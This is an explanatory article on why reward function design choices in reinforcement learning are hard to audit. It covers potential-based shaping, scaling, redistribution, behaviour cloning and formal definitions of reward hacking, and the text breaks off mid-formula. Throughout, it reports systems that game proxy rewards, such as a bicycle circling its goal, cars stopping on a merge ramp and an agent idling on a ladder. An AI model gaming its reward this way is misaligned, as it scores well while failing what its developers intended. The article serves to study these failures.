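# Why reward function design choices are hard to audit: scaling, added terms, redefined features and behaviour cloning

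## What a reward function is and the four ways designers change it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that it scores higher next time. The reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what the system does at each step, or to a finished piece of work such as an answer. Engineers use reinforcement learning for robots, traffic control, recommendation feeds and language models. They supply the reward function instead of specifying how the system should act, and the resulting behaviour depends on that function, the training algorithm, the data and the simulator.

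### Policy, reward and return

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat to introduce the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. At each step, the thermostat reads the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the heater is on. The policy is the system's learned rule for choosing actions, and a sensible policy here is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off above it. The thermostat starts training by switching the heater more or less at random and, over many rounds, moves towards a rule that earns more reward.

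What training maximises is not the reward at any one step but the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards marked down:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of the same reward now if $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 90 per cent if $\gamma = 0.99$. Because most tasks involve chance, the algorithm optimises the average return over many runs.

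The difference between reward and return matters to anyone who reads a reward function. If a car earns one point for every second spent near the speed limit, it can collect more points by taking a longer route, which is easy to miss when looking at the reward for a single second. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) prefer to reason about the return, the total for a whole trip, because they judge its consequences easier to analyse than those of a per-step reward.

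The formula is meant to capture the intended objective, which is what the designers want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, vehicle wear, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car, and they add that passengers, regulators and residents will weigh these differently. Designers can rarely put all of this into a formula, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the objective. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of a recommender system whose engineers may care about users' well-being but have to rely on clicks and watch-time, which they can count.

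### One car, four changes

Suppose a car learning to merge onto a motorway receives a reward of −1 for every second that any nearby car is still on its journey, and −100 for a crash. A designer who dislikes the resulting behaviour can change the reward function in four common ways.

- Scaling: multiply the reward by ten, so that a second costs 10 and a crash 1,000.
- Adding a term: subtract some points whenever a car brakes hard.
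- Redefining a feature: keep the "good traffic" part of the reward and its weight, but measure good traffic by average speed in place of journey time.
- Behaviour cloning: put the reward aside, record human drivers as they merge, and train the policy to copy them.

Multiplying every term in the reward function by ten doesn't change the ranking of policies, because every return grows by the same factor, though a real training algorithm may not learn the same policy. Multiplying only the crash penalty by ten is also called scaling, but it changes the trade-off between crashes and delay. A crash that was penalized as much as 100 seconds of delay is now penalized as much as 1,000 seconds.

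Added terms are common in published work. Of the 19 publications on driving that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 had at least one term that rewarded a way of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, rather than an outcome. In the merging reward from *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019), for example, a car earns between 5 and 20 points for finishing, depending on its type, and loses 5 or 10 for a collision, depending on a priority flag. It loses 5 for making another car brake hard, and the group loses 1 each time a car brakes suddenly inside the merging zone. The penalty for making another car brake hard therefore equals the smaller collision penalty. A collision may still be worse overall, since a crashed car presumably also loses its points for finishing, but the list of penalties alone doesn't settle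 this.

Redefinition is the change a reader is most likely to miss, because the new measure usually sounds like the old one. Average speed, for example, is a reasonable measure of congestion. *Highway Congestion Reduction through Reinforcement Learning Based Eulerian Headway Control* (2024) uses it because slow traffic increases travel time, fuel use and emissions, and aims to maximise each vehicle's percentage gain in speed, averaged over all vehicles. But if one car in twenty stops for good, it loses 100 per cent of its speed, and the average is still positive if the other nineteen gain a little over 5 per cent each. The stopped car's journey time, meanwhile, grows without limit. The paper's controller adjusts following distances and does not hold cars on a ramp, but speed and journey time can still give opposite results when one car waits to merge while the others drive past.

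Unlike the other three methods, behaviour cloning needs no reward. It is a form of supervised learning in which a policy learns from recorded examples to predict what a demonstrator did in each situation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses it to make a starting policy for a merging simulation, by generating data from a standard model of human driving and training a network to imitate that data. In practice, designers often combine behaviour cloning with a reward, using it either as a starting point or as a restraint.

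The four tools also differ in whether they leave an original measure to check against. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes adding to a reward from replacing it. A designer who adds a term trains on the sum but can still score the finished policy on the original reward alone. A designer who redefines a feature can make a similar check only if someone kept recording the old measure.

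### Why designers reach for these tools

Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, give two main reasons why designers change reward functions. First, good behaviour is hard to define, so designers fall back on what they can measure. Nobody has a perfect definition of good driving, but everyone agrees that hitting things is bad. Second, many tasks give rewards too rarely for a system to learn from them. A car that gets feedback only at the end of a trip is like a student whose only graded assignment is the final exam.

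A controller for a real motorway shows both reasons at work. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to save the fuel that traffic burns in stop-and-go waves on the I-24 in Tennessee, by mixing a few automated cars in among human drivers. The objective is the energy use of the traffic as a whole. Because sparse rewards are harder to optimise, they replaced it with proxies that the system can reduce at every step:

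$$r_t = -0.06\,\bar{E}_t - 0.02\,a_t^2 - 0.6\,[\text{gap outside limits}] - 0.005\,\frac{h_t}{v_t}\,[h_t > 10 \text{ and } v_t > 1]$$

$\bar{E}_t$ is the average energy use of the automated car and the 24 cars behind it, $a_t$ is the car's acceleration, $h_t$ its distance in metres from the car ahead and $v_t$ its speed in metres per second. A square bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The energy and acceleration terms come closest to what the team wanted, but alone they would reward a car for stopping or for hanging back much too far. The two gap terms are meant to remove that incentive. With these weights, one step outside the gap limits subtracts 0.6 from the reward, while one step of the hardest braking the car can do (3 m/s²) subtracts 0.18.

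Work of this kind has moved beyond simulation. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the controllers used in a highway test with 100 automated vehicles, the largest traffic-smoothing test of its sort as of 2023. The development steps it covers include reward shaping.

### The same tools in language models

A language model is also a policy. The situation is a prompt, the action is the whole response, and the response usually gets a single score. Lambert notes that implementations therefore mostly set the discount factor to 1. The biggest change is the source of the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. That score is a proxy from the start. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics,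 developers often drop the reward model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the substitute, a verification function that gives a reward only when the response is verifiably correct.

Developers also use imitation here. They first train the model to copy example answers, then train it further with reinforcement learning, typically with a KL penalty that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference policy, here the starting model. In Lambert's notation, the objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL distance. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model can move from the starting model to increase its reward.

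Developers also add signals together, much as the motorway team did. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, report that language models are increasingly trained on several checkable rewards at once, such as the correctness and the format of a call to an outside tool. Developers commonly rescale each reward to a standard spread and add them with fixed weights. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that the effective weights can differ from the chosen ones. When rewards are correlated, the sum counts their shared variation more than once. If the rewards are separated into uncorrelated components, the chosen weights $w$ become $\Sigma^{1/2}w$, where $\Sigma$ is the table of correlations. Suppose a designer gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and format 0.2, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The effective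 weights are then about 0.80 and 0.54, a ratio of roughly three to two instead of the intended four to one.

### The claim that the tools outran the understanding

Gilbert and colleagues name all four tools and write that "this variety of tools has outpaced our understanding of their distinctive effects." They say mechanisms to audit reinforcement learning systems before and after deployment are missing, so designers cannot map how a type of reward function will interact with its setting. They add that the same reward can take many forms at different scales, and they think it unrealistic to hold practitioners responsible for spelling out every one. For the merging car, for example, a penalty of 1 for each second and a single final penalty equal to the number of seconds give the same undiscounted return, but they look different on the page and give a learning algorithm very different help.

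The passage offers no experiment or survey in support, and the white paper qualifies the claim elsewhere. Designers "are not working completely in the dark", since they can run ablations, in which they remove one component, retrain, and compare the behaviour. But according to the paper, guess-and-check ablations can leave several workable reward definitions with no technical basis for choosing one. Later work on driving agents supports the claim that audits are missing. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) looked for a comprehensive way to validate a reward function and found only a manual set of eight sanity checks, some impractical to carry out by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

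Reward definition is one of four design choices in the white paper, each of which carries a risk. It covers scaling, added terms, redefined features and behaviour cloning, and its risk is reward hacking, where a system scores high on the reward but fails the intended objective. The second choice is the horizon, or how far ahead the system plans. If the horizon is too short, a car may slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, and if it is too long, the car may crawl along to save fuel for junctions miles away. The third is what information the system can observe. A car that watches only the road surface shifts the burden of safety onto pedestrians. The fourth is training several agents together, since a fleet that learns as a group can change the traffic it was meant to fit into. The white paper recommends keeping a running document for each system, called a Reward Report. These choices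 interact, which makes a system harder to audit. For example, the braking car and the crawling car could have the same reward function.

### Three questions inside "hard to audit"

"Hard to audit" runs together three difficulties, and evidence about one of them may say little about the others.

*Reading* a reward formula to see what it rewards needs no training run. *HERALD* (2026), which examines rewards for language models that search and cite sources, treats the reward as a program and tests whether it scores an answer that breaks the rules above one that keeps them. It notes that most work evaluates only the trained policy. Even a short formula can be hard to read. In the motorway reward above, the last term switches off at or below 1 metre per second, so it doesn't apply to a stationary car. This can look like a loophole because the safeguard is partly in the penalty for leaving the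 gap limits and partly in a separate rule outside the reward, which forces a stationary car to accelerate once the gap ahead reaches 120 metres.

Even when a reward function is perfectly clear, it may be hard to predict what training will do with it, because the outcome also depends on the algorithm, the horizon and the capacity of the network. When Pan and colleagues trained merging cars with average speed as the reward, smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp.

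Tracing a deployed behaviour back to the reward is hard, and a total score is little help. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, contrasts a reward of 0.42 with a log of the same run, from which an engineer can see that the misses were unsupported guesses about obscure subjects. Tracing is harder still when a system goes on learning after release. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022), in which researchers summarise their own white paper, attributes the difficulty to three things that affect one another: the policy's current parameters, the data it has stored and the environment it acts in. A change in any of them alters later behaviour, which makes it difficult to "back out the cause of failures or successes". If the merging car starts to hesitate on the ramp a year after release, the cause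 may be the hard-braking penalty, or the drivers around it may have learned that it gives way.

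## What theory says about scaling and added terms

Some changes to a reward function cannot alter which policies are best, and a reader can recognise them from the formula before any training run. The proofs apply to Markov decision processes, which are idealised tasks with a fixed set of states and actions, where the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The results are exact in that setting, but they cover few of the terms in working reward functions, because designers usually add terms to change behaviour.

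### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide a system towards a goal. The standard cautionary example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm wanted a system to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It earned reward while approaching the goal, for about half of each lap, and lost none while moving away.

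Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced bugs of this kind to the form of the added reward and described a form that avoids them. The designer picks a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state, such as how close the bicycle is to the goal. Each step from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ then earns the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

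$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Riding towards the goal still earns a bonus, but riding away now loses it again. Along a path through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. As the path gets longer, $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks towards zero, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the system started. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change, even if the potential is a poor guide to the goal. Conversely, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a change that shifts the return of every path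 from a state by the same constant must be potential-based shaping.

In tasks that end, the potential of every terminal state must also be zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes from a 2017 result by Grześ. Suppose a merging car's potential rises from 0 to 10 along the ramp, and the car crashes nine tenths of the way along. Ignoring discounting, it has collected 9 points in bonuses. If the crash state has a potential of zero, the final step subtracts all 9. If the designer computes the potential from the car's position and forgets to set it to zero at a crash, the car keeps the 9 points, whereas it would get no bonus for waiting at the start of the ramp.

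The most helpful potential is the value function $V_*$, the return that the best policy can expect from each state. Nobody knows it in advance, so designers estimate it. Klassen describes a grid in which a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Ng and colleagues estimated each state's value there as minus its distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with such a bonus makes the same updates as a learner without one whose initial estimates already include the potential. The potential therefore works as a first guess, which experience then corrects.

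### A bonus that is safe at one discount factor and ruinous at another

Without the potential form, the harm a bonus does can depend on a number that appears nowhere in the bonus. Suppose a system can finish now for a reward of 10, or go round a two-step loop that pays a bonus $b$ on its second step. It can repeat the loop as often as it likes. Looping for ever returns

$$\gamma b + \gamma^3 b + \gamma^5 b + \dots = \frac{\gamma\, b}{1-\gamma^2}$$

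With a discount factor of 0.9, this equals about 4.74$b$, which exceeds 10 once $b$ is above about 2.11. With 0.95, it equals about 9.74$b$, and the threshold falls to about 1.03. A bonus of 2 is therefore harmless at 0.9, where endless looping returns about 9.5, but at 0.95 endless looping returns about 19.5 and the best policy never finishes. (Looping for a while and then finishing returns a weighted average of what endless looping and finishing immediately return, so it never beats both.) An engineer who raises the discount factor to make a system plan further ahead can therefore make a harmless bonus harmful without changing the reward function.

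A potential-based bonus removes the net gain from each lap of the loop. To give a bonus of 2 on the second step, the designer can set the potential to 0 at the loop's starting state and −2 at its halfway state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the step into the halfway state then gives a reward of −1.8, and the bonus of 2, which arrives one step later, is worth 1.8, so the lap sums to zero. At 0.95 the two amounts are −1.9 and 1.9. They cancel only if the bonus uses the same discount factor as training. If someone changes training to 0.95 but leaves 0.9 in the bonus formula, each lap adds 0.1.

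### Which added terms qualify

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further knowledge of the task, any other kind of added term may make a worse policy optimal. The chapter *Reward Shaping* calls this converse partial because it rests on an assumption about the transition probabilities. It also notes that Porteus had published the underlying invariance in 1975. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a test that is easier to apply. An added term is safe for every original reward if and only if all policies do equally well when that term is the only reward.

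The penalty for hard braking in the merging example fails this test because, as intended, a car that never brakes hard does better on it than a car that does. Potential-based shaping is meant to help a system learn what the original reward already favours. A designer who wants different behaviour has to add a term outside the safe class, and the theorem does not limit the side effects of such a term. This also applies to raising only the crash penalty from 100 to 1,000, which is equivalent to adding a term of −900 per crash.

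Even adding the same constant to every step's reward can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose the merging car loses 1 point at each one-second step, and an engineer adds 2 points per step to make the rewards positive. The car now gains a point every second until it arrives, so it can earn more by delaying its arrival. The constant would be harmless in a task that never ends, because adding $c$ per step is equivalent to shaping with a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. This equivalence doesn't hold in a task that ends, because the final state's potential has to be zero.

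*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) applies the theory to rewards that a language model writes. These rewards do not enforce the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnation, so the theory's guarantee does not cover them. Giving a milestone bonus only once prevents a system from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which path scores best.

Specialists can get the form wrong too. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for designers who want to use arbitrary advice, such as "+1 for moving right or down", without working out a potential by hand. The method learns a potential from the advice during training, and they claimed that it left the best policy unchanged. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021), in *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, showed that this claim was wrong. The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state, so it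 shifts the values of different actions by different amounts, and the system has to add this offset back before choosing an action. The original method skipped that step because it took the offset to be the potential's starting value, zero. When Behboudian and colleagues added the correction, the best policy did stay unchanged, but good advice no longer sped up learning.

### The wider catalogue

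Shaping is one of several changes that can leave a system's behaviour as it was. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to a reward affect which quantities or behaviours computed from it. Besides shaping, they consider multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant and redistributing reward over next states. When an action can have several outcomes, redistribution moves reward between them while keeping the action's average reward the same.

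*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. Measures of the distance between reward functions build on this fact. If only the best policies matter, designers can also make an inferior action as much worse as they like. For example, crash penalties of 100 and 1,000 may give the same best policy if that policy never crashes under either. But Skalse and colleagues note that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking, because training is not certain to find the best policy.

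Changing the rewards can change which route is best even if the individual rewards keep their order. Suppose one route gives a reward of 4 and then 4, while another gives 9 and then 0. Without discounting, the second route has the higher total, 9 to 8. If the designer replaces each reward with its square root, the rewards keep their order, but the first route now has the higher total, 4 to 3.

| What one computes from the reward | Positive scaling | Potential-based shaping | Redistribution over next states |
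|---|---|---|---|
| Best policies | Same | Same | Same |
| Ranking of all policies | Same | Same | Same |
| Softmax policy at a fixed temperature | Changes | Same | Same |
| Noisy choices between whole runs | Changes | Same, if all starting states have equal potential | Changes |
| Noisy choices between fragments of runs | Changes | Changes | Changes |

The noisy choices in the table follow a standard model of human judgement, in which a person picks the worse of two runs more often when their returns are close. An auditor who watches only the best policy in one environment cannot distinguish rewards that differ in any of the three ways. Asking people to compare fragments of runs would reveal more, because a fragment can start or stop anywhere and the potentials at its ends still affect the comparison.

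The invariance can also make a reward easier to understand. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats rewards that differ only by shaping as interchangeable. It represents the potential as a neural network and searches for the equivalent reward that is easiest to interpret.

#### Scaling under a softmax policy

A softmax policy does not always take the best action. It takes better actions more often, according to

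$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{A(s,a')/\alpha}}$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$, the return from taking it and then acting optimally minus the return from acting optimally throughout. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how random the policy is. If there are two actions whose advantages differ by 1, and the temperature is 1, the policy picks the better action 73 per cent of the time. Multiplying the reward by 5 increases the gap to 5 and raises the figure to 99.3 per cent. Multiplying the reward by 0.1 lowers it to 52.5 per cent. If the worse action is cutting in front of another car, the system does so in 27 cases out of 100 at the original scale, in fewer than 1 at the larger scale and in more than 47 at the smaller.

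The best action is the same throughout, so a reader who knows that scaling preserves the best policies could reasonably approve all three versions. But some training methods include a bonus for randomness in the objective, and then the scale of the reward helps determine which policy is optimal. Multiplying the reward by 5 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing the weight of that bonus by 5. The same is true of the weight of a KL penalty.

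#### Redistribution and a change of environment

Suppose a merging car can edge into a gap, after which the driver behind either makes room (outcome X) or closes up (outcome Y). In the simulator, each happens half the time. One reward function gives 4 for X and 0 for Y, and another gives 2 for either. Both give 1 for waiting. Edging in earns an average of 2 under both functions, so they produce the same behaviour, and no test in this simulator can tell them apart from what the car does.

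On the real road, drivers make room only 10 per cent of the time. Edging in is now worth 0.4 under the reward function that rewards only X, so waiting is better. Edging in is still worth 2 under the function that gives 2 for either outcome. If the car does not learn after release, it keeps edging in under both functions, and the question is whether the designers wanted it to. If it keeps learning, the two versions will begin to drive differently.

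Skalse and colleagues prove that this disagreement can be arbitrarily large. For example, a reward of 129.5 for X and −125.5 for Y also averages 2 in the simulator, but it averages −100 on the road. Wherever the probabilities differ between training and deployment, redistribution can give a reward any average in deployment while leaving it looking identical in training. This applies to rewards that depend on outcomes, such as a crash penalty, because a reward that depends only on the current state and action leaves nothing to redistribute. Potential-based shaping does not have this weakness. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* points out that two rewards that differ only by shaping remain equivalent when the environment's probabilities change.

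### Rewarding the means as ends

The value function $V_*$ is the ideal potential, but a designer who uses it directly as the reward can get the worst possible behaviour. A state has high value when good things tend to follow from it, even if nothing good happens there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions in which this value is confused with the reward itself. The paper cites the bicycle example as an early case, although in its version the bicycle circles the goal.

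The paper's example has three states. The reward is 0 in a waiting state, −1 per step on a stepping stone, and a large value $M$ at a goal. An attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds only with a small probability $\varepsilon$. From the stepping stone, the system can stay or move on to the goal, and after the goal it returns to the waiting state. The best policy always tries to move on. With the paper's illustrative values, $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/15$, that policy earns an average reward of about 1.12 per step.

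If the proxy gives a reward for being on the stepping stone, staying there for ever becomes the best policy under the proxy once that reward exceeds $\varepsilon M/(1+\varepsilon)$ per step, a condition derived by Marklund and colleagues. With these values the threshold is 1.25, one sixteenth of the reward for the goal. With $\varepsilon = 1/100$, it is about 0.2, or 1 per cent of the goal's reward. Above the threshold, the system's average true reward falls to −1, the lowest that any policy can get. The theorem by Marklund and colleagues generalises this to any share of $V_*$, however small, that a designer mixes into the true reward. A policy that maximises the mixture gets −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough.

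The failure requires two kinds of state in the environment. Some states must give high reward but be hard to revisit. Others must give reward well below average but be easy to revisit and lead to high reward later. A motorway merge plausibly has both, since a car completes the merge once per trip but can stay beside a promising gap for as long as the traffic allows.

Designers can introduce this confusion by rewarding progress, but it can also come from data. If people judge a step partly by where it leads, a standard method for learning a reward from their choices will include that anticipation in the step's reward. In the simplest case that Marklund and colleagues analyse, where people compare single steps, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant. They see the same pattern in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to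 climb a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. A system trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of the confusion to be too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. Still, the theorem shows that a small reward for a sensible intermediate step can do a large amount of damage.

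### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A proxy might be safe without ranking policies exactly as the true reward does. For example, it could treat some policies as tied, provided it never ranked a worse one above a better one. Building on this idea, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and as unhackable otherwise.

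Their cleaning robot example shows that a proxy can omit part of the true reward and still be unhackable. The true reward is 1 for each room the robot cleans, out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. This pair is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans a given room. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, the pair becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic then earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

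The safe version stops being safe once policies can be random. Compare a robot that cleans the attic half the time, at random, and otherwise cleans nothing, with one that always cleans only the kitchen. The first scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while the second scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same score.

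The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for each pair multiplied by the policy's discounted count of visits to it. Each reward function therefore defines an uphill direction in a space whose coordinates are the visit counts. If two rewards have different uphill directions, some small step goes up for one and down for the other. When the set of policies includes random ones, it fills enough of the space to contain two policies that differ by such a step. The same is true of the sets of nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because they also have volume. A finite set of policies has no volume, and if at least two of its policies behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does nor scores them all equally.

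The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current step. It makes no assumption about how training moves from one policy to the next, so two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, whether or not any algorithm would encounter that pair. Together with the catalogue, this means that any change to a reward beyond scaling, shaping and redistribution makes the old and new rewards hackable, unless one of them is trivial. This includes adding the penalty for hard braking and making any sensible correction to a faulty reward. An auditor who required every change to be unhackable would therefore reject almost all of them.

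Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and true rewards alike, although a policy with a low proxy score and a high true score is usually no threat. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. They still conclude that developers should use a learned reward to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and then validate that policy before release.

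*Correlated Proxies* proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking, which starts from a base policy such as typical human driving. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and also describes it as less strict. An auditor could apply it by comparing the true returns of the two policies, but only if somebody can measure the true reward.

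### What the proofs leave out of training

The invariance theorems compare finished policies. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), they don't guarantee how fast a system learns, and a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the task. Bahrpeyma similarly says the guarantees show that shaping is safe, but not that it helps. Laud and DeJong's partial explanation of the benefit, from 2003, is that shaping shortens the wait between an action and an informative reward.

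Training algorithms also use quantities other than the full return. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) examines a navigation task in which the system sees only its immediate surroundings and learns with PPO, a widely used algorithm. PPO works with the reward at each step, the sum of rewards over short stretches, and rewards normalised by the software. Shaping changes all three, even when it leaves the best policy unchanged.

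For example, suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and the map contains lava that ends the episode. Lava is a terminal state, so its potential has to be zero. Stepping into lava far from the goal therefore raises the potential sharply and produces a large bonus. Over a whole episode, the bonuses sum to the same amount whether the system dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best choice. But a system that has barely begun to learn gets the bonus as soon as it steps into the lava, so the paper predicts that shaping will increase deaths early in training.

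Time limits also weaken the guarantee slightly. The cancellation leaves the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$, which vanishes only if the episode never ends. With the paper's limit of 324 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, shaping can change the difference between two policies' returns by up to about 8 per cent of the largest potential. That could be enough to reverse the order of two policies with similar returns.

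Details that make no difference in theory can also matter in experiments. Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state leaves the best policy unchanged, but Müller and Kudenko (2025), whose work Bahrpeyma reviews, found that such a shift measurably improved shaping in deep reinforcement learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared ordinary and potential-based shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally but were much less sensitive to their scale. The insensitivity fits the theorem, since no multiple of a potential-based term can change the best policy, but the size of the speed-up could only be found by training.

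## Behaviour cloning as a way to specify behaviour

Behaviour cloning uses no reward, so the theorems about shaping and scaling have nothing to apply to. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the usual objective for predicting a demonstrator's recorded actions as

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i\mid x_h^i)}$$

There are $n$ recordings of $H$ steps each. At step $h$ of recording $i$, the demonstrator faced situation $x_h^i$ and took action $a_h^i$, and $\pi(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)$ is the probability the policy gives that action. Minimising the sum picks the policy under which the recordings are most likely, a method called maximum likelihood. Developers use the same formula to train language models to predict the next word.

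### The demonstrations take the place of the reward

The formula has no term for crashes or traffic and is the same for a careful driver and a reckless one, so an auditor can't tell from it what the car will do. The designers specify the behaviour they want through the data. If 80 of 100 recorded drivers wait in some situation and 20 cut in, the best-fitting policy cuts in 20 per cent of the time. If someone doubles the recordings of the drivers who cut in, the figure rises to 33 per cent. The mix of demonstrators therefore works like a weight that nobody writes down. The auditor has to find out who the demonstrators were, what they were trying to do and which recordings the designers threw away. With language models, the demonstrator may be an earlier model, and the new model then copies its quirks.

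Filtering the training data can by itself change a policy considerably. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from the robotaxi company Waymo, cloned human driving in San Francisco using the same objective on three sets of recordings. A policy failed a ten-second test if the car hit something or left the road. On the hardest 1 per cent of test scenarios, the policy trained on all 6.4 million segments failed 9.74 per cent of the time. Training on 400,000 segments from the hardest tenth of a separate collection cut this to 5.79 per cent. Training on only the hardest 1 per cent, or 40,000 segments, gave 7.66 per cent.

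"Hardest" here means that a classifier predicted Waymo's own planning software would crash, or nearly crash, when it re-drove the segment in simulation. The classifier had learned from about 86,000 examples labelled by people. An auditor of the cloned policy would therefore need to examine the classifier, its labels and the planning software as well. Lu and colleagues also estimated the actions in the recordings (steering and acceleration) from the vehicles' logged positions.

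### Errors that grow with the length of the task

Unlike a program that labels photographs, a cloned policy affects what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this can make small errors compound. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations that the demonstrator meets. After one error, the car may be in a situation the demonstrator never met, and the policy may keep making mistakes until the end. An error at the first of $T$ steps can therefore lead to $T$ mistakes, an error at the second to $T-1$, and so on. The total is about $\varepsilon T^2/2$, though the bound is usually stated as $\varepsilon T^2$. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a merge of 100 decisions, independent errors would average 0.1 per merge, while the worst case is about 5.

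Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds of interaction, in place of a single fixed set of recordings. Foster and colleagues showed that plain cloning can do better than the quadratic bound suggests. They consider the probability that the copy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a run, where the older analysis counts wrong actions step by step. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, this probability is the same whichever of the two is driving, because they follow the same path until they first disagree. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss in expected return is then at most

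$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

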